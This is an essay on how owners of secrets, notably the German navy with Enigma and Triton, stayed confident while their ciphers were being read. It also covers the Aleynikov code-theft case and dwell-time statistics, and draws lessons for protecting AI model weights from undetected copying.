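# Historical overconfidence in secrecy that hid ongoing compromise, and its bearing on AI model weights

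## What it means for a secret to be compromised without its owner knowing

Governments, armies and companies protect their secrets with ciphers, locked rooms, staff checks and limits on computer access. Now and then an adversary gets past these protections and the owner goes on believing the secret is safe, sometimes for decades. The best-known case is Enigma, the family of rotor cipher machines that the German armed forces used to encipher radio messages in the Second World War. The Allies read a great deal of that traffic. German officers investigated the possibility more than once and each time concluded that Enigma was secure. Companies that build AI models now face the same problem, because their most valuable asset is stored in files that a thief could copy.

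In September 1942 British interrogators recorded two German prisoners of war disagreeing about their navy's codes. One, a radio operator from a German submarine, said that the Germans had often cracked the British code, for example in the Norwegian campaign, but that it was "absolutely impossible" for the British to crack the German navy's. The other, a commando, replied that everyone says that of their own code. When the radio operator protested, the commando put it down to the "silly ideas people have". The exchange opens the Naval Submarine League's digest of a 1985 article by Timothy Mulligan.

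The commando was at least mostly right. *Delusions of Intelligence*, Ratcliff's history of how the Germans lost Enigma without noticing, describes how Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, read the German navy's Home Waters traffic from August 1941 until the end of the war. But in February 1942 the navy gave the U-boats a machine with a fourth rotor for their cipher, Triton, and Bletchley Park could not read it until December. So if the radioman meant the cipher of his own service, his claim was true when he made it that autumn. It was false by Christmas, and no radio operator at sea could have noticed the change.

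The commando presumably knew nothing about any of this. His point was that people who rely on a code call it unbreakable whether or not it is, so a listener learns little from the claim.

### A theft that leaves the original in place

Someone who photographs a secret document can leave the original in the drawer, so its owner, unlike the owner of a stolen car, finds nothing missing. Until 1967, New York's criminal law did not adequately cover this kind of theft. Judge Fahey recounts in *The People v. Sergey Aleynikov* that a person who stole the blueprints of a secret process committed larceny, but a person who secretly photographed them and left them in place did not, because he had taken no "property".

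The case before Fahey's court, the highest in the state, concerned Aleynikov, a programmer at the bank Goldman Sachs. On 5 June 2009, his last day there, he compressed and encrypted a large quantity of source code from the bank's high-frequency trading system and uploaded it to a server in Germany. Goldman blocked most websites of that kind but had overlooked this one. He then erased the compressed files and deleted the copying commands from the log on his computer. The bank's trading went on as before, and his lawyers relied partly on this in his defence, arguing that he had never meant to deprive Goldman of anything. The court upheld his conviction, holding that a person can appropriate something without depriving its owner of it.

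Goldman discovered the copying about three weeks later. Its security staff found two unauthorized transfers, one of over 13 megabytes and one of over 4.5, traced them to his machine, and recovered the deleted commands from a backup on the bank's own network. All of this evidence came from the act of copying. The code itself was unchanged, so inspecting it would not have revealed that anyone else had it.

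Nuclear material is easier to guard than a secret because its loss can be measured. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material, bases its safeguards on accountancy. Inspectors measure how much plutonium a plant holds and compare the result with the plant's books. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", and removing that much would leave a shortfall of eight kilograms. The owner of a secret cannot make a similar check, because copying a secret leaves the original in place.

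### Compromise, detection and dwell time

The word "compromise" can mean either an event or somebody's knowledge of that event. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists nine definitions from government standards in its entry for *compromise*. One defines a compromise as "a judgment, based on the preponderance of the evidence", that an unauthorized disclosure has occurred. Another defines it as the disclosure of classified data to people without authority to receive it. Others include a disclosure that *may* have occurred.

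To check whether a security office is right about its secrets, we have to define a secret as compromised when an adversary has obtained it, or the means to read it, whether or not its owner knows. The first of these definitions depends instead on the owner's judgment. By that definition, the German navy's ciphers were not compromised in 1942 from the navy's point of view, because its officers had judged that they were not. This definition might suit a security office, which can act only on its own conclusions.

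Detection probability is the chance that a compromise, if it happened, would have been noticed by a given date. It doesn't depend on whether a compromise has happened, so a company that keeps no logs has a detection probability near zero even if nobody has ever broken in. The probability can rise over time because evidence sometimes turns up late, as when an auditor reads an old log, a spy defects, or a government opens an archive. IAEA planners can set a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity of nuclear material within a given period, then choose how often and how thoroughly to inspect. Doing the same for a secret seems much harder, because the inspector has nothing to weigh.

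Dwell time is the time between an intruder's first access and the discovery of the intrusion. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarizes the computer break-ins that the security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days across all cases and 122 days for espionage. It reached nearly 400 days for BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that intruders install on network devices that ordinary security software does not monitor. Many organizations delete their logs after 90 days, so a victim who discovers an intrusion this late can no longer work out how the intruder got in or how far they went. The victim was the first to detect the intrusion in 52% of the investigations, and in the rest the first evidence came from outside.

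These figures are biased because they come only from intrusions that somebody discovered. An undiscovered intrusion has no dwell time yet and isn't counted in the median, so the typical figure for competent spies is probably longer than 122 days, though nobody can say by how much. The compromise of Enigma, for example, had a dwell time of about 34 years. The Allies first broke the German air force's general key, meaning the machine settings shared by its main network, in early 1940, and the dwell time ended when the British government admitted to reading Enigma in 1974.

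Owners try to shorten dwell time through counterintelligence, the work of finding and stopping an adversary's spying. Because the secret itself shows no sign of compromise, counterintelligence officers question staff, recruit sources in the adversary's service, and study the adversary's conduct for signs that it knows too much. The German navy was well placed to study its adversary's conduct because its codebreakers were reading British naval messages and could search them for hints. They did so, and how they interpreted the hints is a large part of the Enigma story.

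### Protection, belief and evidence

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2008), in *The Difference Between Feeling and Reality in Security*, distinguishes the feeling of security from the reality, since people can feel secure when they are not and be secure without feeling it. In *The Psychology of Security*, Schneier (2007) describes the reality as mathematical, based on how probable the various risks are and how well the countermeasures work. He thinks the two tend to converge when people notice what is happening, which requires enough good and bad examples to learn from and not too much emotion. People can learn fairly soon from crime rates that a burglar alarm is worthless. But if there were no terrorist attacks before a national antiterrorism system was introduced and none after, it is very hard to tell whether the system did anything.

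Secrets seem to be an even worse case than terrorist attacks, which are at least visible. Owners don't notice a successful theft of information, so they can't learn from it. They see only failed thefts, clumsy thefts and quiet days, and their confidence can grow for a long time as a result.

For this reason, Schneier's distinction between the feeling and the reality of security needs a third element, the evidence on which the feeling rests. Triton, a U-boat cipher, shows that all three can differ. Its protection strengthened sharply in February 1942 and collapsed that December, but German belief in it hardly changed, so the belief was not tracking the facts. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, recalled that the ciphers were "checked and rechecked" during the war and that each check concluded the enemy could not read them.

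The clearest example is from 1970, when Captain Heinz Bonatz, a former head of the German navy's codebreaking service, published a history of its successes. A Polish book had already claimed in 1967 that Polish cryptologists had solved Enigma. Bonatz accepted that the Allies had captured machines from U-boats but denied that they could have read the traffic regularly. According to Ratcliff, he argued that the navy had taken precautions against the loss of a machine and that Allied specialists had confirmed to him in conversation that the cipher was secure. He also believed that his own service would have seen signs of a break in the Allied messages it was reading, and that the Allies would surely have boasted of such a triumph.

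Two of Bonatz's reasons depend entirely on what the Allies chose to tell a former enemy while the British were still keeping the secret. He would have met with the same silence and reassurance whether the Allies had read nothing or, as was the case, an enormous amount, and evidence that would look the same either way cannot support a belief. His point about the intercepts is better, because a careless enemy might have given himself away there, but the Allies knew of that danger and worked hard to disguise what they knew.

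### The four combinations and what they cost

A secret is either safe or compromised, and its owner is either confident or doubtful. (Both are matters of degree, of course.)

| | The owner is confident | The owner is doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| The secret is safe | Work goes on at full speed, and rightly | The owner pays for inquiries and changes that were not necessary |
| The secret is compromised | The owner keeps using the channel and plans on a lead that no longer exists | The owner can change the channel, or plan for a rival who knows |

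An owner who is confident that a secret is safe sees the same things from day to day whether or not it has been compromised: the original is in its place, the system works, and no alarm has sounded.

False confidence in their cipher harmed the U-boats in two ways. Each message sent in the broken cipher gave the enemy something new, so the loss grew for as long as the channel stayed open. The Germans also looked elsewhere for the cause of their losses. After the disastrous losses of May 1943, Dönitz pulled most of his boats out of the North Atlantic and concentrated on countering Allied radar, but he left the Triton cipher in place. That August, an agent inside the US Navy warned the Germans that the Americans were reading Enigma. Little action followed, according to *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007), a Times Higher Education review of Ratcliff's book.

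If the secret is a design or a formula, most of the harm is done when it is copied, and tightening security afterwards cannot undo that. An owner who wrongly believes the secret is safe can also make bad plans. A state that believes its rival is years behind will base its production, diplomacy and safety precautions on that gap, and all of them will be wrong if the rival already has the blueprints.

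The Allies also had a compromised cipher, but they doubted its security. *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence*, a postwar history, covers their Naval Cipher No. 3, which the Germans were reading. The Allies suspected this but had difficulty proving it until May 1943, and they introduced a new cipher on 10 June. Their doubt did not make them safe at once, and the history also covers their delay in reacting. But it did lead them to replace the cipher, whereas the German navy remained confident in Triton and never replaced it.

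Writers on security failures tend to forget that doubting a secret that is still safe also does harm. A new cipher has to reach every ship. Colleagues under suspicion work badly, and some of them leave. Restrictions keep information from people who could have used it. Dönitz seems to have had such false doubts in April 1941, when he worried about his ciphers some weeks before the British boarded U-110 and seized its cipher machine. Mulligan treats those fears as premature. Nuclear inspectors quantify this kind of error. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes how an advisory group proposed provisional figures to the IAEA in 1977 for both the detection probability and the false alarm probability. An inspector who raises the alarm at every small discrepancy will catch more diversions but will also accuse more states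 that diverted nothing. Whether owners should be more suspicious therefore depends on how likely each mistake is and how much harm it would do.

### Four grounds for confidence, and the question about AI

Owners who wrongly believed their secrets were safe usually had a reason beyond complacency, and the same few reasons come up across very different cases.

Enigma's users had calculated that the machine had too many possible settings for any enemy to try them all, but this did not protect them from an enemy who could find the right setting another way. An official inquiry in October 1941 also examined the suspicious incidents and found another cause for each. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, relied on compartmentalization, which means giving each person only the information their task requires. That limits what one spy can take, unless the spy's task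 is close to the centre of the work. Some owners trusted a supplier, a procedure or a long-serving colleague that nobody had thought to check. It is not foolish to rely on any of these, but each can leave an owner just as confident after a theft as before it.

AI developers could give much the same reasons. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. As with Goldman's code, copying the weights leaves the original intact, so the developer's own model would keep answering users as before. The weights are also more like a blueprint than a cipher, because the developer cannot recall them once a rival has them. But an intruder who stays in the network can take the next model too.

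Grading how well model weights are protected, as the research organization RAND does with its Security Levels, might partly show how much to trust a developer's or government's belief that its weights are safe. But a grade describes how hard the weights would be to steal, not whether they have already been stolen. The belief is evidence that no theft has happened only to the extent that the owner would likely have noticed one by now.

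## Why Enigma's calculated strength misled its users

The Germans had counted Enigma's possible settings correctly, but the codebreakers in Warsaw and at Bletchley Park found ways to avoid trying them all. German experts gradually understood how an enemy might do this, but most thought it would take too much effort.

### How the machine worked

Enigma looked like a typewriter with a panel of lamps in place of the paper. Pressing a key sent a current through the machine and lit the lamp for the cipher letter. Ostwald and Weierud (2016) trace the current's path in *History and Modern Cryptanalysis of Enigma's Pluggable Reflector*. It goes first to the plugboard, a panel at the front where short cables swap pairs of letters. If a cable joins A and X, pressing A sends the current onward as if X had been pressed. The current then crosses three rotors, which are wheels with 26 contacts on each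 face and fixed wiring in between, and it usually leaves each rotor at a different letter from the one where it entered. After the last rotor it reaches the reflector, which joins its contacts in pairs and sends the current back through the rotors by a different route, through the plugboard again, and on to a lamp.

The right-hand rotor advances one place with every keystroke, so the wiring between keys and lamps changes for every letter. Once every 26 keystrokes, a notch on that rotor also advances the middle rotor, and the middle rotor advances the left-hand one much less often.

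Sender and receiver had to set their machines identically. A printed sheet gave them the daily key: which rotors to insert and in what order, where to fix the movable ring that carried each rotor's notch, and which letters to join on the plugboard. For each message the sender also chose a message setting, the three letters to which he turned the rotors before he began typing, and sent it disguised at the head of the message. The receiver then typed the cipher text and read the plain text off the lamps. This worked because the reflector's contacts were paired, so if E became W at some setting, W became E at the same setting.

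### Counting the keys

The key space of a cipher machine is the number of its possible settings. An army operator put in three rotors chosen from a box of five, and the order mattered, which gives 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 rotor orders. Each of the three rotors could start in any of 26 positions, which gives 26 × 26 × 26 = 17,576. With ten cables on the plugboard, there are 230,230 ways to choose which 20 of the 26 letters receive a cable and 19 × 17 × 15 × … × 1 = 654,729,075 ways to pair those 20 letters off. Multiplying these gives 150,738,274,937,250 pluggings, and the whole product is

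60 × 17,576 × 150,738,274,937,250 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁰.

This total leaves out the ring settings, which multiply it by 676. Miller, writing for the US National Security Agency, includes them and gets about 10²³.

A device that tested a million settings a second would need about five million years to try every setting in the smaller of these totals. Miller thinks numbers of this size gave the Germans their complete confidence in Enigma, and quotes one German cryptographer who had analysed the question. The cryptographer conceded that the machine was solvable in theory, but considered a solution so impractical that users could treat the machine as unsolvable, provided they handled the keys correctly.

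However, a cipher can have an enormous key space and still be weak. In a newspaper cryptogram, each letter of the alphabet stands for some other letter throughout the puzzle. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to scramble an alphabet, more than two million times Enigma's 1.6 × 10²⁰, yet people solve these puzzles by hand. They work out one letter and use it to work out the next, instead of trying whole alphabets. The size of the key space measures the work facing an attacker who has to test each complete key separately. It is only an upper limit on the work for an attacker who can test and reject part of a key on its own.

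### Guessing the text instead of the key

The reflector joins its contacts in pairs, so the current always returns by a different path from the one it took in. The lamp for E therefore cannot light when the operator presses E, and the machine never enciphers a letter as itself.

This seems a harmless quirk, but it helps anyone who has a crib, a stretch of plain text that a codebreaker guesses to lie behind a stretch of cipher text. The codebreaker slides the crib along the cipher text and rejects every position where the same letter appears in both. Ostwald and Weierud print a German air force message that the British intercepted on 11 March 1945, which begins KTZDYUXZIPBGGNLPHS. It prescribes terms for different kinds of operation. Suppose a codebreaker expects the word BEGRIFFE ("terms") somewhere near the start:

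| Crib starts at letter | Cipher text | Crib | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Z I P B G G N L | B E G R I F F E | Possible |
| 9 | I P B G G N L P | B E G R I F F E | Possible |
| 10 | P B G G N L P H | B E G R I F F E | Impossible: G falls on G |
| 11 | B G G N L P H S | B E G R I F F E | Impossible: B falls on B, G on G |

The word starts at the ninth letter, but the test does not rule out the eighth, so it does not identify the right position by itself. An eight-letter crib eliminates only about a quarter of the wrong positions, while a 25-letter crib eliminates over 60%.

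With the crib in place, the codebreaker can attack the rotors and the plugboard separately. (This message went through a rewirable reflector, but suppose it went through the ordinary one, whose wiring the British knew.) Under the crib, B pairs with I at the ninth letter of the message, I with G at the thirteenth, and G with B at the eleventh, forming a loop. The codebreaker assumes a rotor order and starting position, then guesses that a cable joins B to A. At the ninth letter, the current then enters the rotors at A, and the known wiring determines where it comes out. If it comes out at K, a cable must join K to I. At the thirteenth letter, feeding in K gives the letter cabled to G, say T. The guess is wrong if feeding in T at the eleventh letter gives anything but A, the letter assumed to be cabled to B.

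B has only 26 possible partners, counting the case where it has no cable. If all 26 guesses lead to contradictions, the rotor setting is wrong no matter how the operator plugged the rest of the board. A single loop is a weak test because, on average, about one of the 26 guesses avoids contradiction by chance, so codebreakers wanted longer cribs with several loops.

Alan Turing, a mathematician at Bletchley Park, designed the bombe to do this electrically, and his colleague Gordon Welchman improved it. The machine contained many copies of the Enigma rotors, so it could test a guess against the whole crib almost at once. It had to run through 1,054,560 rotor settings (60 × 17,576). It did not have to search the 150 trillion pluggings, because it determined the cable connections as it ran. The ring settings mostly did not matter either, as long as the middle rotor stayed still for the length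 of the crib.

The plugboard was still a real improvement in security against people working by hand. *The Breaking of German Naval Enigma* recounts how hand methods failed against the naval traffic of 26 April 1940 because the Germans were using ten cables. The German armed forces had recently gone from six cables to ten, which made the key space about 1,500 times larger. But the extra cables did not change the number of rotor settings the bombe had to test. The first bombe had just arrived, and it found the key after a fortnight's work, using a crib from an operator's log.

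### Cribs, and the indicator that operators typed twice

A bombe was useless without a crib, and German signallers supplied plenty. Stations used stock phrases day after day. They also re-sent messages nearly word for word under a second key or in a weaker cipher, so a codebreaker who had read one version had a crib for the other. The brief coded reports sent by ships in action provided more. A key-space calculation assumes that the enemy knows nothing about the message, but by the middle of the war the British often knew a good deal about it before they tried to break it.

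Before the war, the Poles had found a different way to break Enigma that needed no crib. German army operators had to choose a three-letter message setting and type it twice, at a starting position that the whole network shared that day, so that a receiver could spot a garbled transmission. Each message therefore began with six cipher letters. The first and fourth stood for the same letter, as did the second and fifth, and the third and sixth.

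Suppose one of the day's messages had K in first place and R in fourth, another had R first and B fourth, and a third had B first and K fourth. K leads to R, R to B, and B back to K, which makes a closed chain of three letters. With enough messages, the whole alphabet falls into such chains. Marian Rejewski, one of three mathematicians whom the Polish cipher bureau hired in 1932, realised that the plugboard affects which letters are in each chain, but the chains' lengths depend only on the rotors. The German army then had just three rotors, which could go in six orders, each with 17,576 starting positions, so the Poles could look up a day's pattern among 105,456 possibilities and ignore the plugboard until later.

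Rejewski saw the weakness of the doubled setting within a few months. Weierud and Zabell (2019), in *German Mathematicians and Cryptology in WWII*, call it a gross insecurity and say the Germans did not see it for nearly a decade. The weakness also let the Poles work out the wiring of the rotors. In 1938 the German army introduced two more rotors, which should have shut the Poles out, but poor coordination between the German services let Rejewski recover the new wiring too.

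### What German experts thought an attack would need

German cryptographers re-examined the indicator procedure after they captured evidence of the Polish success. According to Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, an internal history for the National Security Agency, they agreed that typing the setting twice was a weakness and that in special cases an enemy could recover keys from it. They thought this would require either a special deciphering machine or a long run on Hollerith equipment, which sorted and counted punched cards, and they doubted that the Poles had undertaken "so great a task". The Poles had in fact built a machine for the purpose, the bomba, and the British later gave theirs a similar name. The Germans tightened the procedure in 1940, added the extra plugboard cables, and regarded the matter as closed.

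German cryptographers came closer to the truth as the war went on. The US Army Security Agency's *Notes on German High Level Cryptography and Cryptanalysis* (1946), which draws on interrogations and captured papers, finds that they knew by 1943 at the latest that a suitable crib could break the army Enigma in theory. A German naval report of 10 July 1944 called a solution conceivable if the enemy went to "extraordinary mechanical outlay". The report said that a suitable machine could be imagined, but that the navy had none and was not considering one, because the question did not seem to justify such difficult construction. According to Meyer, the army's war diary for 1944 also mentions a general solution for some cases using an extensive mechanical aid.

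The naval writers predicted what the enemy would do from what they themselves would have thought worthwhile. Their estimate may have been a reasonable guide to the navy's own budget, but Britain depended on Atlantic shipping for its survival, so it had far more reason to pay for such a machine. Weierud and Zabell think that the German military could not imagine a government devoting as many resources to codebreaking as Britain and the United States did. Meyer gives a figure of 13,000 people for two wartime codebreaking centres.

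Lieutenant Hans-Joachim Frowein of the German navy showed how few resources an attack on Enigma could require. In July 1944 the navy, worried about U-boat losses, asked him to study the machine's security. He knew nothing about Enigma when he started. He had a staff of two officers and ten men at first, but later had only two capable assistants. By January 1945 he had found an attack that needed a crib of 25 letters. For the three-rotor machine, his method used a catalogue of 70,000 punched cards, which an enemy could have prepared at the start of the war and used until the end. The Army Security Agency estimated that the sorting would take roughly 220 machine-hours, so ten sorting machines could have tested one crib in a day.

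The crib was probably 25 letters long, not 50 as Meyer says, because Weierud and Zabell, like the Army Security Agency, take the shorter figure from the report of Frowein's 1945 interrogation.

Frowein received a medal. He thought the machine's main weakness was that the right-hand rotor moved its neighbour at only one point in each revolution, and the navy ordered a change of rotors with only months of the war left. His study had taken half a year and a handful of people, and the navy could have asked someone to do the same work in 1940.

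### Improvements that came late or went wrong

By 1944 German engineers had designed several changes that might have defeated the bombe. One was a reflector that the operator could rewire with plugs. Enigma's manufacturer proposed the idea in 1929 to the German military's cipher office, which replied that it was not interested. Ostwald and Weierud suspect that its staff did not know enough about machine ciphers to judge the proposal, though there was also a contractual difficulty. The armed forces changed their minds in 1940 and ordered more than 11,000 reflectors that year. The air force put the first ones into service on 1 January 1944.

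The new reflector multiplied the key space by 316,234,143,225. Bletchley Park had good reason to fear it, because a bombe relied on knowing the reflector's wiring. The Army Security Agency thought that if the Germans had adopted it everywhere, only a few solutions would have remained, and those would have stopped for lack of fresh cribs. But the air force reserved it for its most sensitive messages and sent the rest through the old reflector, using the same key sheet for both. A codebreaker who solved an ordinary message already had the rotor order, ring settings and plugboard for the sensitive ones, and only had to work out the reflector. The army found the device too much trouble and used it on a single key late in the war. The navy planned to introduce it in 1942 but never did.

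The air force also introduced the Uhr ("clock"), a dial that attached to the plugboard and switched between many pluggings. Operators misused it, and the Allies solved that traffic too.

The variable-notch rotor might have improved Enigma's security the most. It let the user change the points at which one rotor pushed the next, so the rotors would have moved irregularly, as they did in the American cipher machine SIGABA. The Army Security Agency believed that this component alone would probably have prevented the Allies from reading Enigma after 1942 if the Germans had produced it in quantity. According to Meyer, the manufacturer was ready to start production in February 1943, but the authorities put off the decision because they still considered Enigma secure. An order for 8,000 followed in July 1944 and later rose to 12,000. The factory had nearly completed them when Germany surrendered.

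### Confidence in Tunny

Some German officers lost confidence in Enigma and moved their secrets to a machine they trusted more. The army's high-level links used teleprinters with a cipher attachment, the SZ40 and its successors, which the British called Tunny. In 1943 the German air force told its signals intelligence staff in northern Italy to send secret material by cipher teleprinter and use Enigma only in exceptional cases. Towards the end of the war, a general responsible for cipher security similarly recommended in his lectures that top secret material go by courier or cipher teleprinter. The Allies were reading Tunny as well, but Meyer finds that German trust in it never wavered.

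In 1937 Erich Hüttenhain, the first mathematician in the German armed forces' cipher department, and his colleague Fritz Menzer discovered that they could solve a message enciphered on the original SZ40 within two days. The engineers responded by making some of the machine's wheels move irregularly.

The remedy introduced a new weakness. A teleprinter letter consists of five electrical pulses, each on or off, and the machine disguised it by adding pulses from two sets of wheels. One set moved with every letter, but after the change the other sometimes stood still. When it did, it added the same pulses to two letters in a row, and those pulses cancelled out if a codebreaker compared the two. By comparing letters this way throughout a long message, the British could detect the pattern of the regular wheels and remove that layer of the cipher. They built an electronic machine, Colossus, to do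 the counting. Hüttenhain and Menzer were right about the old machine, but finding one fault may have made it easier to believe that the repaired version had none.

### Statistics or organisation

Ratcliff argues that the Germans failed because they counted Enigma's possible keys and took the result as a measure of security. Miller thinks much the same, and the explanation fits at least the early improvements to Enigma, since adding cables to the plugboard makes the number of keys grow very fast. But some Germans knew better than to rely on such counts. Waldemar Werther, who directed air force codebreaking on parts of the Eastern Front, complained that trained mathematicians often merely calculated how many possibilities a system allowed, while somebody else broke it.

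The statistical explanation works less well for the later years. By 1943 German cryptographers knew that a crib could beat the machine, and in 1944 the navy had that conclusion in writing. Anyone who had followed the argument would have known that an attacker did not need to search 10²⁰ keys. The Germans were now relying on a guess about how much money and labour the enemy would spend, rather than on statistics.

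Weierud and Zabell judge the German assessments of Enigma and Tunny "partly right but mostly wrong". They blame the way the armed forces used their mathematicians, who included some of the best in the country. Most of these mathematicians joined in 1940 or later, when the machines were already in service. Before 1939 the army had no unit devoted solely to the security of its own communications. Engineers designed a cipher machine first and showed it to codebreakers afterwards, if at all. Walter Fricke, one of the army's cryptographers, told his interrogators that he and his colleagues had always wanted to attack German messages as they would foreign ones, but never saw any real traffic. They could therefore calculate how a crib would affect Enigma's security, but not find out how many cribs German operators were providing.

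Much of this evidence comes from men explaining a defeat to the victors, and the interrogators noticed that these men regularly blamed officers who knew nothing about ciphers. When the Allies asked Otto Buggisch, an army mathematician, after the war what was wrong with Enigma, he gave an excellent list of its weaknesses: the regular movement of the right-hand rotor, the rare movement of the other two, the small number of rotors and the fixed reflector. The naval report, Frowein's late assignment and the orders for variable-notch rotors all date from during the war, so the case for an organisational failure does not depend on his word.

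The British could also overrate a cipher that was strong on paper. The German Foreign Office used a one-time pad, which is unbreakable if its numbers are truly random and each page is used only once. These numbers weren't random, because they came from a printing machine whose wheels turned according to a formula. Britain's codebreaking service considered the system unbreakable until American codebreakers attacked it in 1944. Calculation and proof seem to have misled capable people on both sides, at least until someone attacked the system as it was actually used.

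The German army gave its experts little chance to do that and little authority when they found something. Fricke recalled that in 1942 all the army's hand ciphers were solvable. When the cryptographers reported this, the communications staff answered that Germany had won all its battles so far with those ciphers and there was no need to burden the troops with new ones.

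## How German investigators explained away the signs of codebreaking

German estimates of Enigma's strength were guesses about what an enemy could do and would fund. From the first weeks of the war, the Germans also had evidence of what their enemies had done, and officers examined it in a series of inquiries between 1939 and 1944. They often identified the right incidents to worry about, but each time they blamed something other than codebreaking, such as a captured codebook, a traitor, radar, or direction-finding, which locates a ship by taking bearings on its radio signals from several places.

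### The Wicher case

Warsaw held out until 27 September 1939, which gave the Polish cipher bureau time to evacuate its mathematicians and destroy many of its records. The surviving papers alarmed the Germans. According to Meyer, their cryptanalysts obtained decrypts of German messages and signs that the bureau had had an extraordinarily secret section. Other papers showed unusually large salaries for two mathematics students from Posen. The Germans later learned that the Poles had called the project Wicher, Polish for "storm", and used the name for their own investigation.

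The papers then went to a Captain Kempe in the army, who was on bad terms with Wilhelm Fenner of the armed forces' cipher department. Kempe told Fenner that the Poles had clearly broken Enigma, but because of their quarrel he never let him see the documents. Fenner had helped to develop Enigma's plugboard, and even after the war he would not state as a fact that the Poles had succeeded. He thought they might occasionally have read a "depth", a set of messages that careless operators had enciphered on the same settings. Since a codebreaker can read a depth without solving the machine, this explanation accounted for the decrypts without implying that Enigma itself had been broken.

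The army's cryptographers found a real fault, which was that operators typed the message setting twice, and the Germans abolished the practice in 1940. The Polish papers may not have prompted this. *Case ‘Wicher’* (2014), a blog post that draws on the war diary of the army's codebreaking agency, cites the army mathematician Otto Buggisch, who told his interrogators that the change came out of standard security studies. The change defeated the main Polish method, so the Germans had some reason to think they had fixed the fault, and according to Meyer they apparently "had no further doubts".

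The investigators still did not know what the weakness had been. In February 1942 the army agency received deciphered German radio messages from captured Polish files and had to find out whether the Poles had obtained them by treason or by codebreaking, and which cipher was involved. That July its head and an official of the Abwehr, the German military intelligence service, questioned imprisoned Polish intelligence officers. The police had arrested some of the wrong people, and the others either volunteered nothing or had been too junior to know anything useful. The prisoners admitted only that they had solved a hand cipher used by the German army and police.

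A better opportunity came in 1943 or 1944, when two Polish officers in a camp at Hamburg told Dr Pietsch, who headed the army agency's mathematical research, that the Poles had read part of the army's Enigma traffic for several years before the war. The officers, a lieutenant colonel and a major, had both run sections of the Warsaw bureau, but neither could explain the method. The Germans had never captured, or never questioned, the young mathematicians who could. The officers also said that a sudden German change had ended the reading, though they were unsure of the date. The Germans concluded that the problem was an old one and dropped it, but Polish codebreakers had escaped to France and continued to solve a few Enigma keys there.

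Buggisch claimed that Pietsch "did not bother" to get the details of the Polish method. *Case 'Wicher'* treats this as nonsensical and suggests that Buggisch either knew no more or was trying to mislead his interrogators. The details would have been out of date, because by then the British were using cribs and bombes, which no prisoner from the Warsaw bureau could have described. But a German mathematician who had understood the Polish method would have known that a handful of people could work out new keys by mathematics, without a traitor's help.

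The Germans also received hints about the British and American codebreaking effort. An Allied prisoner in North Africa said the two countries were working together with a "very large joint 'park'" of Hollerith punched-card machines. Nobody followed up the report, and Meyer thinks somebody who passed it on mistook the name Bletchley Park for an ordinary noun. Late in 1943 a German officer who had escaped in North Africa described a large American deciphering organisation with the same equipment, but the Germans could not confirm his story.

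### The naval inquiry of autumn 1941

Admiral Dönitz controlled his U-boats by radio, spreading them in long patrol lines across the routes where he expected convoys. The cipher machine from U-110 and cipher documents captured from German weather ships helped the British read those messages. According to the Naval Submarine League's digest of Mulligan's article, the British were reading U-boat messages about 41 hours after transmission by September 1941 and within 26 hours by October. That was often soon enough to steer a convoy around a patrol line.

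Dönitz noticed that convoys were eluding him, and early in September he asked the Naval War Staff whether the enemy might have his code. The evidence at his headquarters was confusing. His command's log, *F.d.U./B.d.U.'S War Log* (1941), records that a large group of boats hunted a Gibraltar-bound convoy for several days without finding it. In the entry for 6 September, the command blamed poor visibility and guessed that the convoy had gone farther west. Three days later U-85 met another convoy off Greenland, and by 11 September five boats had together claimed about 20 of its ships. That same day Dönitz extended a patrol line west of Ireland because aircraft sighting reports indicated that the enemy knew of the line and could avoid it.

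Fog, distance and aircraft did spoil operations, so an empty search was often not a sign of a broken cipher. But on 16 September Dönitz noted that boats on passage had sighted by far the most convoys, more or less by accident, while the patrol lines he had set up to catch convoys had often found none. He presumed that the enemy was learning the positions of the lines by some method he had not discovered. But he had recently cut the number of people who knew about operations and had begun enciphering grid positions. He thought these measures entitled him to assume that the enemy was getting nothing from German communications, so he formed another line.

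On 19 September the Naval War Staff assured Dönitz that "a penetration of our cipher does not come into question". Even so, it authorised extra security measures and began a full investigation into whether the cipher had been penetrated. On 28 September he learned that a British submarine had surprised U-67 and U-111 at a refuelling rendezvous in the Cape Verde Islands. He told the staff that either the enemy had compromised the ciphers or somebody had committed treason.

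The investigators reported on 24 October. They had collected evidence that the British might be reading the ciphers, and for each of four cases they asked which source of intelligence was most likely.

The investigators began with a British message of 6 September that German codebreakers had intercepted. It gave a "surprising representation" of U-boats in the southern Atlantic when the boats were still on their way there and supposedly keeping radio silence. The investigators pointed out that the three boats had radioed their positions when west of Spain, and that one had sunk a Dutch tanker on the way. The British could therefore have worked out where the boats were heading from direction-finding and sightings. This was possible, but the point about the tanker is doubtful. The log for the first half of September records only one sinking by the three boats then heading south, on 10 September.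 Unless the investigators meant an earlier ship, that was too late to explain a message of the 6th.

In the Cape Verde case, the investigators thought that if the British had known three U-boats were meeting, they would hardly have sent only one submarine to trap them. They decided that it had more likely been inspecting places where southbound boats might take on supplies. They did note that U-111 had arranged the meeting by radio and named the bay. That message went out in a cipher that the British were reading within two days, which explains the submarine's presence much more simply.

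The report also considered captured equipment. The British had taken the German supply ship *Gedania* and claimed to have captured U-570 intact, so they might well have an Enigma machine. The investigators accepted that this could in theory let the enemy read messages as soon as they were sent. But they believed the radio crews had had time to destroy the most important code books, and British newspaper reports seemed to confirm this for U-570. They thought that if even one main element of the system was missing, the enemy would face laborious trial and error with little chance of success. They may have been right about U-570. But the British had gained access to the cipher through U-110 and the weather ships, which do not appear among the report's four cases. The British went on reading messages in the old cipher by the following afternoon.

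In the remaining case, the Germans had decoded a British directive of 17 September that regulated the flow of shipping on either side of the St Paul Rocks, where the North and South Atlantic meet. The directive seemed to show knowledge of U-boat patrols. The investigators attributed this knowledge to Allied and neutral sightings, aircraft that watched the U-boats' routes to and from port, efficient direction-finding, and a careful British staff that combined this information. They added that too many people had access to the codes to rule out betrayal.

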